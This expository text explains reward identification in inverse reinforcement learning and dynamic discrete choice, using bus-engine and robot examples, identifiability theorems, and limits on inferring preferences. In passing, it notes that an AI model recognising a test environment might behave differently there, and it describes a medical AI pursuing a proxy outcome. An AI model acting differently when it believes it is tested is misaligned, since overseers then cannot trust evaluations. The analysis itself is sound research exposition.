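In 2010 Brian Ziebart and coauthors reached the same equations from a different starting point. Their method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, starts with recordings of an expert, such as a driver, and a list of features that may matter to them, such as distance and tolls. Many policies would produce the same average features as the recordings, and the method picks the most random one because that choice requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data. It measures randomness by entropy, −Σ *π*(*a*|*s*) log *π*(*a*|*s*), which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely.

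Rawat and Rust explain that the chosen policy is also the best one for an agent that receives a bonus equal to its entropy at every step. In each state, such an agent chooses probabilities *p*ₐ that maximize

Σ *p*ₐ*Q*(*s*, *a*) − Σ *p*ₐ log *p*ₐ.

The probabilities must sum to one, so at the maximum *Q*(*s*, *a*) − log *p*ₐ is the same for every action. Each *p*ₐ is therefore proportional to e^(*Q*(*s*, *a*)), which is the softmax again. Substituting these probabilities into the expression gives log Σ e^(*Q*(*s*, *a*)), which is Rust's formula for *V*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the full proof. The same reward produces the same policy in both models, so no record of states and actions can distinguish the two.

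The entropy bonus equals the average shock of the actions Zurcher chooses in Rust's model. He tends to choose an action when its shock is favourable, and the average shock of an action he chooses is −log *π*(*a*|*s*). Averaging this over the actions gives the entropy. Rawat and Rust doubt that people value randomness for its own sake, and prefer the explanation that people know things the analyst does not. The two explanations fit equally well, but they give different reasons for a surprising choice. In Rust's model, Zurcher had a good reason that the records omit.

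Engineers and economists usually want the reward for different purposes. Engineers often want a machine to do what the expert did. An early version of Ziebart's method correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of held-out routes taken by Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Google Maps has used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to recommend better routes. Economists more often want counterfactuals, which can be wrong if the recovered reward is wrong.

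### Why choices do not determine the reward

Suppose we know the policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Taking logs of the softmax for two actions and subtracting gives

log *π*(*a*|*s*) − log *π*(*a*′|*s*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*′).

The choices therefore give us differences in long-run value between actions, but not the values themselves. With |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, the policy contains |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, while an unrestricted reward contains |*S*||*A*|. With Rust's 90 mileage intervals and two actions, the policy gives 90 equations for 180 unknowns.

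We can write down all the rewards that fit. Take any function *h* that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

*r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*).

At each step, the agent loses *h*(*s*) for leaving state *s* and gains *h*(*s*′), discounted by one step, for entering the next state *s*′. Each gain cancels the next loss, so over the whole future only −*h* of the starting state remains, which the agent's choices cannot affect.

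To check this, suppose that *Q* and *V* solve the smoothed Bellman equation for *r*. Subtracting *h*(*s*) from both gives a solution for *r*ₕ, because

*r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) + *β* E[*V*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*′)] = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* E[*V*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *h*(*s*).

All actions in a state lose the same amount of long-run value, so the softmax probabilities stay the same and the two rewards are observationally equivalent.

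No other rewards fit. Suppose that *r*₁ and *r*₂ lead to the same policy, with values *V*₁ and *V*₂. For each of them, *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*) + log *π*(*a*|*s*), so

*r*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*) + log *π*(*a*|*s*) − *β* E[*V*(*s*′)].

When we subtract one reward from the other, the log terms cancel and the difference has the form above, with *h* = *V*₁ − *V*₂. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established this result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had studied the same transformation in 1999 as a way to help a machine learn faster without changing what it learns to do. They called it potential-based reward shaping.

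If we choose *h* = *V*, the new reward is the log of the policy, log *π*(*a*|*s*). With this reward, *V* is zero in every state, so the discount factor makes no difference. So any softmax policy, even a far-sighted agent's, could also have come from an agent that ignores the future. This is why Rust's two discount factors fitted equally well once the cost curve could take any form.

### Two rewards for one bus

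A two-state example shows when the ambiguity matters. A bus engine is either new or old, and each year the manager keeps or replaces it. A new engine that he keeps has an even chance of being old the next year, and an old one that he keeps stays old. Replacing either kind gives him a new engine the next year. His discount factor is 0.9.

Under reward A, a new engine costs nothing to run, an old one costs 2 a year, and replacing either costs 5. Solving the smoothed Bellman equation gives a value of −12.4 for a new engine and −15.2 for an old one. The manager replaces 2.3 percent of new engines and 38 percent of old ones each year.

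For an equivalent reward, B, we set *h* to 0 for a new engine and −4 for an old one:

- Keeping a new engine: 0 + 0.9 × ½ × (−4) − 0 = −1.8
- Keeping an old engine: −2 + 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = −1.6
- Replacing a new engine: −5 + 0 − 0 = −5
- Replacing an old engine: −5 + 0 + 4 = −1

Under B, old engines are slightly cheaper to run than new ones and much cheaper to replace. Both rewards fit the manager's behaviour exactly. But suppose the company moves its buses to longer routes, so that every new engine the manager keeps is old a year later.

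| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a new engine | 0 | −1.8 |
| Keep an old engine | −2 | −1.6 |
| Replace a new engine | −5 | −5 |
| Replace an old engine | −5 | −1 |
| New engines replaced each year, original routes | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Old engines replaced each year, original routes | 38% | 38% |
| New engines replaced each year, longer routes | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Old engines replaced each year, longer routes | 20% | 47% |

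The two rewards now predict opposite changes. Under A, the benefit of replacing an old engine is a period of free running. Longer routes shorten that period, so the manager replaces fewer old engines. Under B, the drawback of replacing an old engine is that the manager then has a new one, which would cost 5 to replace. Longer routes shorten the time that engine stays new, so he replaces more old engines.

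The rewards disagree because *r*ₕ contains E[*h*(*s*′)], which depends on the transition probabilities. The payments cancel exactly on the original routes. On the longer routes, B still contains −1.8 for keeping a new engine, but cancellation now requires −3.6.

Robots have the same problem when their bodies change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Justin Fu and coauthors trained a simulated four-legged robot to imitate an expert and then disabled two of its legs. With one imitation method, the learned reward depended on how the original body moved, and the robot failed completely. With another, the robot learned to crawl, because the method was designed to separate the reward from the part that *h* can absorb. Fu's guarantee for this separation requires that the reward depend only on the state and that transitions be deterministic. Kang adds that the states must be suitably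 connected and the training must reach an exact optimum. The bus problem doesn't meet the condition on the reward, because replacing an engine costs money whatever state it is in, so the reward also depends on the action.

### Fixing one reward in each state

The usual remedy in econometrics is a normalization. The analyst picks one action in each state, the anchor action, and assumes that its reward is known. This supplies the |*S*| missing numbers. For the anchor action *a*₀, the formula for the reward becomes

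*V*(*s*) = *r*(*s*, *a*₀) + *β* E[*V*(*s*′)] − log *π*(*a*₀|*s*),

where E now averages over the states that follow the anchor action. The only unknowns are the values *V*, and because *β* is less than 1 these linear equations have exactly one solution. The same formula then gives the reward of every other action.

In the two-state example, suppose the analyst takes replacement as the anchor, with a reward of −5 in both states. The logs of the replacement probabilities are −3.76 and −0.96, so

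*V*(new) = −5 + 0.9*V*(new) + 3.76, which gives −12.4

*V*(old) = −5 + 0.9 × (−12.4) + 0.96 = −15.2.

The reward for keeping an old engine is then −15.2 − 0.48 + 0.9 × 15.2, or −2, as in reward A. If the analyst instead believes that replacing an old engine costs only 1, *V*(old) is −11.2 and the calculation gives reward B. Both rewards fit the data perfectly, so no test of fit would detect a wrong anchor.

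Kang calls the anchor a normalization and not a restriction, because it does not limit the preferences the model can represent. This is right in the sense that the model can still produce every policy. But Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can lead to wrong counterfactuals, as the longer routes show. Only part of the anchor is a convention. Adding the same number to all four rewards doesn't change behaviour on any route, so the analyst can choose the overall level. But the difference between the cost of replacing an old engine and a new one is a fact about the workshop, and it determines whether the forecast is 20 or 47 percent.

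Economists often set the anchor's reward to zero in every state. If replacement really costs 5 in both states, this adds 5 to every reward, and the forecast for the longer routes stays correct. But if the cost differs between states, setting the reward to zero wrongly assumes that the cost is the same in both.

Rust instead assumed that the replacement cost, which he estimated, was the same at every mileage, and he set the running cost of a fresh engine to zero. In the two-state example, these assumptions rule out B and every other alternative to A. The first assumption is an exclusion restriction because it lets mileage affect running costs but not the replacement cost. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) point out in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* that it could fail because the net cost of replacement may depend on the old engine's resale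 value, which may fall with mileage.

Sometimes an anchor has a natural justification. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and coauthors look at people who read fiction online in episodes. After each episode, a reader either continues or stops. Lee and coauthors set the reward for stopping to zero and treat stopping as final, so it has no later consequences either. With the value of stopping fixed, they can separate a reader's enjoyment of an episode from the hope that the story will improve. They use the estimated rewards to compare pricing plans, and find that a publisher can earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free.

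The zero is believable here because someone who gives up a story gets nothing more from it, whichever episode they had reached, whereas a bus company has an engine whether it keeps the old one or replaces it. The assumption could still fail if readers who stop at a cliffhanger stay frustrated, or if many of them come back later. A publisher could check its records for returning readers.

In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove that the analyst needs to know only the average reward in each state under some known policy, not the reward of any single action. This average could come from a separate data set in which researchers observed rewards.

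### Predictions that do not depend on the anchor

Some counterfactual predictions are the same for every reward that fits the choices. Suppose the government pays the bus company 1 for each engine it replaces. Under both reward A and reward B, the share of old engines replaced each year rises from 38 to 53 percent. The payment adds the same known amount to both rewards, so they still differ only by the terms in *h*, which cancel as before.

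A and B give different forecasts for a 20 percent discount on replacements. Under A the discount saves 1 on every engine, so the forecast is again 53 percent. Under B it saves 1 on a new engine but only 0.2 on an old one, and the forecast is 42 percent. An analyst who had set the replacement cost to zero would predict no change.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a general condition for telling such cases apart, and an analyst can check it using only the transition probabilities and the planned change. If the transitions stay the same, three changes to the reward are safe in every environment: adding amounts fixed in advance, multiplying all rewards by the same factor, and adding the same number to all of them. The amounts fixed in advance may vary between states and actions, but they must not depend on the estimated rewards. Any other change to the reward is safe only if the transition probabilities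 have special properties. Removing an action is also safe if the transitions for the remaining actions stay the same.

Applied researchers often simulate percentage changes, such as subsidies that pay a fixed share of the cost of entering a market. They have done this for exporters, supermarkets, nursing homes and hard drive makers. Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate. Analysts cannot use the firm's choices alone to separate its entry cost, its fixed operating cost and the scrap value it receives when it leaves, so they usually set one of these to zero. If they wrongly set the fixed cost to zero, operating looks too profitable. The model then needs a high entry cost to explain why the firm does not enter more often, and a high scrap value to explain why it ever leaves. A subsidy that pays a share of this inflated entry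 cost makes it profitable for the firm in the model to enter and leave repeatedly, which the firm would not do under its true costs. If analysts instead set the scrap value to zero, the model can even predict a response to the subsidy in the wrong direction.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found a similar problem in data on American farmland, where owners choose each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study by Paul Scott had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. They added farmland resale prices, which they treated as a measurement of *V*. Once *V* is known, the formula for the reward needs no anchor. Using these prices, they rejected Scott's assumption that those switching costs were zero, though the test depends on further assumptions about how the land market works.

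Correcting the zeros did not change the forecast of how planting would respond in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns. But for a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a tax on fertilizer, one of the two models predicted that farmers would plant more and the other that they would plant less.

We can also use the choices to rank policies, even though they don't reveal the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues show that we can use the log of the observed policy in place of the true reward when we compare the long-run rewards of any two policies. Suppose we start with an old engine and leave out the shocks. Under reward A, the long-run reward is −20 if we never replace an engine and −18.97 if we replace every old engine but no new ones. Under reward B, the figures are −16 and −14.97. Replacing old engines is better by 1.03 in both cases, and using the log of the policy would give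 the same difference. The comparison must use the original discount factor and transition probabilities.

Choices reveal how the agent would respond to changes in the transitions, like the longer bus routes, only under restrictive conditions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find one useful exception, which applies when part of the reward depends, in a form the analyst knows, on something the agent cannot influence, such as the market price of a crop. If prices vary enough, the choices identify that part of the reward. The analyst can then predict how the agent would respond if prices became more volatile, provided the assumed form is correct.

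For other counterfactuals, an analyst can report the range of predictions from all the rewards that fit the choices. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop this kind of partial identification in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. In the two-state example, the range for old engines on the longer routes includes both 20 and 47 percent. Outside evidence can narrow the range. An invoice showing that an old engine cost as much to replace as a new one would rule out B, and so would watching the manager for long enough on the longer routes.

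## Watching one agent in two environments

Rewards A and B predict different behaviour on the longer bus routes, so watching the manager on both sets of routes shows which of the two is wrong. Watching both also rules out every other alternative to A. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that an agent's choices in two environments determine its reward function up to an additive constant, provided the reward is the same in both and the environments differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors.

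The proof uses the formula that gives the reward from a policy and a value function. In environment 1,

*r*(*s*, *a*) = *V*₁(*s*) + log *π*₁(*a*|*s*) − *β*₁ E₁[*V*₁(*s*′)].

The policy alone does not reveal *V*₁. Environment 2 gives a similar formula with its own policy, discount factor, transition probabilities and unknown values *V*₂. Since both formulas equal the same reward, we can set them equal to each other:

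*V*₁(*s*) − *β*₁ E₁[*V*₁(*s*′)] − *V*₂(*s*) + *β*₂ E₂[*V*₂(*s*′)] = log *π*₂(*a*|*s*) − log *π*₁(*a*|*s*).

The reward cancels. The right side contains only observed choices, and the left side is linear in the unknown values. Each state and action gives one equation, and there are 2|*S*| unknowns, so two actions give as many equations as unknowns.

The solution is never unique, because adding *c* to every reward raises *V*₁ by *c*/(1 − *β*₁) and *V*₂ by *c*/(1 − *β*₂) but changes no choices. The coefficient matrix therefore has rank at most 2|*S*| − 1. If it reaches that rank, only *c* is left undetermined, and substituting *V*₁ into the first formula gives the reward up to that constant.

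Cao and colleagues stated their condition in terms of the solutions to these equations, which is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it is equivalent to the rank condition, and that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Their matrix has one block of rows for each action *a*,

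(*I* − *β*₁*T*₁ₐ,  *I* − *β*₂*T*₂ₐ),

where *I* is the identity matrix and *T*₁ₐ and *T*₂ₐ contain the transition probabilities for that action. In the equations above, the second half has a minus sign, but this does not affect the rank.

### The bus on two routes

Let *N* and *O* be the values of having a new and an old engine on the original routes, and *N*′ and *O*′ the values on the longer ones. The manager's replacement rates are 2.3 and 38 percent on the original routes and 3.3 and 20 percent on the longer ones. Taking logs of the unrounded probabilities gives four equations:

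- Replacing a new engine: 0.1*N* − 3.763 = 0.1*N*′ − 3.407
- Keeping an old engine: 0.1*O* − 0.482 = 0.1*O*′ − 0.226
- Replacing an old engine: *O* − 0.9*N* − 0.961 = *O*′ − 0.9*N*′ − 1.599
- Keeping a new engine: 0.55*N* − 0.45*O* − 0.023 = *N*′ − 0.9*O*′ − 0.034

The first two equations give *N* − *N*′ = 3.56 and *O* − *O*′ = 2.56. Substituting these into the last equation gives *N* − *O* = 2.8, whereas under reward B it would be −1.2. The matrix has rank 3, as the condition requires, so one of the four equations is redundant. The equation for replacing an old engine agrees with the others apart from rounding, which partially tests the assumptions, as an extra instrument would.

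With *N* − *O* known, the reward formula shows that replacing an old engine costs the same as replacing a new one. Keeping a new engine is worth 5 more than replacing it, and keeping an old one is worth 3 more. This is reward A. With data from only the original routes, the analyst had to assume that the two replacement costs were equal, but can now infer this from the agent's choices.

The result is less useful if the environments are too similar. To find *N* − *O*, we divided by 0.45, the discount factor times the increase in the chance that a new engine ages, from 50 to 100 percent. If the chance had risen only to 51 percent, we would have divided by 0.009, and any error in the estimated choice probabilities would have affected *N* − *O* about fifty times as much. Rolland and colleagues give a safeguard for when the transition probabilities are themselves estimates. The analyst calculates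 the second-smallest singular value of the matrix, which measures how far it is from losing rank. If this value is large enough compared with the possible error in the estimates, the true matrix also passes the rank test.

Changing only the discount factor also works for the bus. In a simulation with ten states and five actions, Cao and colleagues first fitted a reward to the choices of one agent with a discount factor of 0.95. The fitted reward reproduced the choices almost perfectly but was wrong. When they added the choices of a second agent with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with a small numerical error. It would be hard to find two real people who want exactly the same things and differ only in patience, by a known amount.

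### Second environments that add nothing

Most pairs of environments pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs with 18 states and five actions, and every pair passed. Failures come from special structure, but such structure is common in practice.

Suppose a manager who keeps a new engine has a 50 percent chance of having an old one next year. The chance is 90 percent if he keeps an old engine, and 10 percent if he replaces either kind, because some rebuilt engines are bad. At a second garage, all these chances are 5 percentage points higher. The matrix now has rank 2, one less than required. The manager's choices depend only on how the chances differ between keeping and replacing. These differences are the same at both garages, so he behaves the same way at both, and an observer learns nothing more by watching him at the second.

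Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify an agent's objective whenever part of the state, such as the weather, develops independently of the agent's actions and of everything else. For example, if a delivery robot chooses between a covered and an open route, its choices can show how much worse the open route is in the rain, but not how bad rain itself is for the robot, because the robot never chooses the weather.

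This kind of ignorance may not affect predictions, since the robot will not control the weather in the next environment either. Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether two observed environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third. The third environment adds |*S*| unknown values, and the first two are enough exactly when adding its equations also raises the rank by |*S*|. If the rank rises by more, watching the agent in the third environment would rule out some of the remaining rewards, so those rewards must imply different behaviour there.

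They tried this on a standard model of a firm that invests while its productivity varies at random. With two environments, the matrix had rank 552, but identifying the reward required rank 799. Even so, the two environments were enough to predict the firm's investment in a third, where productivity was much more volatile. The reward became identifiable once they assumed it was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, because that left only three unknown weights.

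### One environment with a deadline

A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Suppose the bus company will close on a known date. In the last year the manager has no future to consider, so his choices depend only on the immediate rewards. He replaces 4.7 percent of old engines under reward A and 65 percent under reward B, although the two rewards predict the same choices without a deadline. In the year before, he also considers what each engine will be worth to him in the last year, and the change in his choices between the two years reveals how those values differ. Each number of years remaining therefore acts as a separate environment with the same reward.

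*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows when this is enough for a softmax agent in an environment without randomness. Such an agent follows a path with probability proportional to e raised to the path's total reward, so the frequencies of different paths from the same starting point show how their totals differ. The analyst then has to solve another set of linear equations to divide the totals into rewards for single steps.

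These equations do not always have a unique solution. For example, an agent that must move to an adjacent square of a chessboard at every step alternates between black and white. Ignoring discounting, adding 1 to the reward for every action on a black square and subtracting 1 for every action on a white square changes the total by the same amount for all paths of a given length from the same start, so the agent's choices stay the same. If the agent can also stay where it is, some paths spend more steps on black squares than others, and this ambiguity disappears.

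Kim and colleagues turn this into a general test. They draw a graph with a point for each combination of state and action, and an arrow wherever one can follow another. If the agent can get from any point to any other, the reward is identifiable with a long enough deadline exactly when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. One state where the agent can stay put is enough, because staying creates a loop of length 1. So they advise a neuroscientist who wants to learn what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stay still.

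Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with randomness, as long as the agent's actions give it enough control over which state comes next. They also note that each run passes through each stage before the deadline only once, so an observer needs many runs to estimate the policy.

### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can design environments can learn the reward much faster. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that always takes the best action and whose reward depends only on the state. Because there are no random shocks to set a unit, the agent's choices don't determine the scale of the reward or its additive constant. Amin and Singh consider this ambiguity harmless. They want to distinguish between rewards that imply the same behavior in the environments observed so far but different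 behavior in others.

Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can impose any transition probabilities, the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically. A simple design shows why so few can be enough. Suppose the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0. The experimenter lets the agent choose between staying in some other state forever and entering a lottery with equal chances of the best and worst states. If the agent prefers the lottery, the other state is worth less than one half, and the next environment can offer a one-in-four chance of the best state. Each environment halves the remaining range, so ten of them narrow it to about a thousandth. The experimenter can also offer a different lottery in every state at once, because the agent's policy specifies a choice in each state.

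Real experimenters usually have a limited set of environments to choose from, such as the terrains available for a test drive. For this case, Amin and Singh recommend greedily picking, at each step, the environment that will reveal the most about the reward. They prove that this does as well as the best possible plan, up to logarithmic factors.

Under a proposal called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine act together, and the person can actively show the machine what they want. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the person's reward remains ambiguous if all of this happens in one environment, so the person's help does not remove the need for varied environments.

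### The ant with two disabled legs

The simulated robot that learned to crawl after losing the use of two legs comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). Fu and colleagues observed an expert in only one environment and compensated by restricting the form of the reward.

The method trains two systems against each other. A neural network learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's, and the learner adjusts its policy until the network can no longer tell them apart. If the network can use any function of states and actions, the best reward it can extract is the log of the expert's policy. When the expert has four working legs, this reward favors a gait that uses all four, which is useless to a robot with only two working legs.

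Fu and colleagues therefore divided the network's output into *g*(*s*) + *βh*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*), where *g* depends only on the state. The terms in *h* can absorb the ambiguity from potential shaping. They kept *g* as the reward and used it to train the injured ant. They call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward whatever the transition probabilities are, and they prove that only a reward that depends on the state alone can have this property.

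Later researchers have had mixed success with the method used in the ant test. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the test with the original code but could not match the performance Fu and colleagues reported. Its own method did produce a reward that taught the injured ant to crawl. *oIRL* (2020) doubled the length of all the ant's legs in one test and shortened one leg in another, and Fu's method did worse than its own in both. According to *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), success also depends on the algorithm that trains the learner. In one of its tests, rewards transferred well when learned with an algorithm called PPO but poorly when learned with another called SAC.

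Cao and colleagues also found a gap in Fu's proof. The proof requires that the states be linked, meaning roughly that the agent often has a chance of moving to either of two states from the same place. This is not enough if the agent has too few actions. An agent with only one action could visit every state at random and reveal nothing about its reward. The ant experiment is good evidence that a learned reward can transfer to a new body, but weaker evidence that this method will reliably find such a reward.

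### What has to stay the same

Comparing environments identifies a reward only if the reward is the same in all of them. This is an exclusion restriction, meaning that the environment may affect what happens after each action but not how much the agent values it. Suppose a new engine costs 1 a year to run on the longer routes, because it wears out within the year, and the other rewards are unchanged. An analyst who assumes a single reward will find one that fits the choices on both sets of routes exactly, and the spare equation will still hold. But under that reward, replacing an old engine costs 2.2 more than replacing a new one, although the true costs are equal.

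The agent must also know how the new environment works. If the manager has not noticed that engines now age faster, his choices will not change. An analyst who thinks the manager has noticed will again get a perfect fit, but will conclude that the manager doesn't mind whether his engine next year is new or old, and that replacing an old engine costs 2.8 less than replacing a new one.

Finally, the analyst must know the agent's choice rule, including how random its choices are, and the agent must follow that rule in both environments. Rolland and colleagues show that their results hold for a wider class of rules than the softmax, but the analyst still has to know which one applies. An AI model that recognises one environment as a test might follow a different rule there.

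Drug trials depend on a similar assumption, since comparing a tablet with a slow-release capsule works only if elimination stays the same between doses. Doctors can test kidney function separately, but what an agent wants is harder to measure independently. An observer can return the agent to the first environment and check whether it behaves as before. This would reveal a lasting change in its reward, but not a change that applies only in the second environment, like the extra running cost on the longer routes.

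### Predicting an AI agent after a shift

An AI agent may have to act in a new environment before anyone has watched it there. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can infer from its past behaviour about what it will do. The observer sees how much utility each decision produced, on a scale from 0 to 1, but does not know the agent's beliefs about cause and effect, which reverses the usual problem. The paper assumes that the agent has a causal model of the world, chooses the decision with the highest average utility under that model, and is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment.

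In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A patient's blood pressure, *Z*, is 0 or 1, and the outcome is good or bad. In the familiar environment, 40 percent of patients have *Z* = 1. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients taking a second drug, which sets *Z* to 1 for everyone. But nobody has seen how the other 60 percent respond to either treatment when *Z* is 1.

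The AI may believe anything about those patients. If *p* is the share of patients who already had *Z* = 1 and *m* is a treatment's average utility among them, the AI's estimate of the treatment's average utility after the shift can lie anywhere between

*pm* and *pm* + 1 − *p*.

The lower bound assumes that the treatment fails for everyone else, and the upper bound assumes that it works for all of them. Manski's bounds for people who do not answer a survey use the same reasoning. When the agent also considers other information about the patient, the formula is longer but the logic is the same. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision exactly when another decision's lower bound is above the first decision's upper bound.

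The range is 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1 and 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. These overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. One causal model that fits all the data predicts that treatment 1 will work for 80 percent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 percent, while another predicts 40 percent and 80 percent. In this case, no results among the observed patients could have shown which treatment is better. The gap between the treatments in that group can contribute at most *p* to the difference in average utility, and the uncertainty about everyone else is 1 − *p*, so the observed results can decide between the treatments only if *p* is more than one half.

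Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens under other assumptions. For each treatment, the table shows the smallest advantage over the other that the AI could believe it has. If that number were positive, the observer could rule out the other treatment.

| Situation | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No information | −1 | −1 |
| Second drug sets *Z* to 1, AI is grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
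| Same, but the AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Same, but the AI pursues a close proxy for the outcome | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, 90 percent with *Z* = 1 for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |

In the fourth row, the AI has learned to pursue its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90 percent of cases where the true outcome is good. If the observer knew nothing about how the AI's measure related to the true outcome, both bounds would return to −1. The same happens if the AI learns that the causes of blood pressure will change but nobody knows how, and then no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision.

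The bounds narrow if the observer has seen the agent in several environments, especially ones in which experimenters had already set some of the variables that the shift will change. Knowing the causal structure also helps. If the observer and the AI both know that a measured patient characteristic explains any non-causal link between blood pressure and outcomes, the patients who already had *Z* = 1 provide evidence about the other patients.

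## People who plan badly: separating what they want from how they err

The methods described so far assume that the observer knows the agent's behavioural model, usually the softmax. A softmax agent makes only random mistakes, and it makes a mistake less often the more reward that mistake loses. People also make systematic mistakes. They put off unpleasant tasks, misjudge probabilities and forget things, and an observer who takes these errors for preferences will infer the wrong reward.

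Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot infer both a person's reward and their errors from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases, and the observer sees only the resulting policy. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because we can always choose a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is.

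Suppose a beginner keeps losing at chess. Each of these explanations fits every move she makes:

| What she wants | How she plans | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Imperfectly | Help her win |
| To lose | As she would if she planned imperfectly and wanted the opposite | Help her lose |
| Nothing | She makes these moves whatever the reward | It doesn't matter |
| To make exactly these moves | She always picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Leave her alone |
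| To avoid exactly these moves | She always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop her |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. A second environment ruled out the wrong rewards for the bus manager, whose way of planning we knew, but it doesn't help here. If we also watch her play poker, we can extend each explanation to cover that too.

This ignorance limits how well a machine can help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and coauthors that whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible. Suppose one of two buttons gives the person a reward of 1 and the other gives −1. Pressing the wrong button loses 2 compared with pressing the right one. A machine that doesn't know which is which can do no better than toss a coin, which loses 1 on average.

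### Does simplicity favour the sensible explanation?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate pairs, though they look contrived, are about as simple as any explanation can be. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. If they are right, scientists' usual preference for simple explanations does not rule these pairs out.

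The shortest program that describes a planner and reward fitting the behaviour can be extended to describe a degenerate pair. One added instruction applies the planner to the reward to produce the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into such a pair, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to the action the policy takes and 0 to all others. If these additions have length *c*, no explanation can be more than *c* shorter than the shortest degenerate one. The reversed explanation, in which the beginner wants to lose, is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one.

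The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the language to express these few operations briefly, as ordinary languages do.

A more serious gap is that the proof shows only that the degenerate explanations are close to the shortest possible length. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's prior probability. If *c* is 100 bits, the proof still allows the sensible explanation to be 100 bits shorter than the degenerate ones and therefore 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable. Simplicity fails as a guide only if the sensible explanation is also considerably longer than the policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture.

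Their evidence for the conjecture includes anchoring, the effect of irrelevant numbers on people's judgements. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to specify the size of every such bias. The policy already contains much of this information, since it includes what a person offers after seeing each number. But it does not include which offer, if any, reflects what the chocolate is worth to her. Somebody has to add that judgement, and such judgements vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. The conjecture is therefore plausible, though nobody can calculate the lengths involved.

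Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake that do not come from observing behaviour. Economists have studied in detail how much such assumptions help with one bias.

### Impatience and present bias

Many people prefer one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but also prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. No constant discount factor can produce both choices, since both involve waiting a day for a second apple. Economists explain the reversal by present bias, an extra penalty on every reward that is not immediate. An immediate reward has weight 1, and a reward *t* periods away has weight *κβ*ᵗ, where *β* is the ordinary discount factor and *κ* is the present-bias factor. (Most papers on the subject write *δ* for our *β* and *β* for our *κ*.) If *κ* is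 0.4 and *β* is 1, two apples tomorrow are worth 0.8 of an apple today, so the person takes the one apple today. When the choice is a year away, two apples are worth 0.8 and one is worth 0.4, so the person prefers to wait the extra day.

With present bias, the data determine even less. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that for any values of *κ* and *β*, some reward function fits the choices perfectly, even after the analyst fixes the reward of an anchor action. To separate impatience from tastes, they use a variable that changes an action's future consequences but is assumed not to affect its immediate reward (an exclusion restriction).

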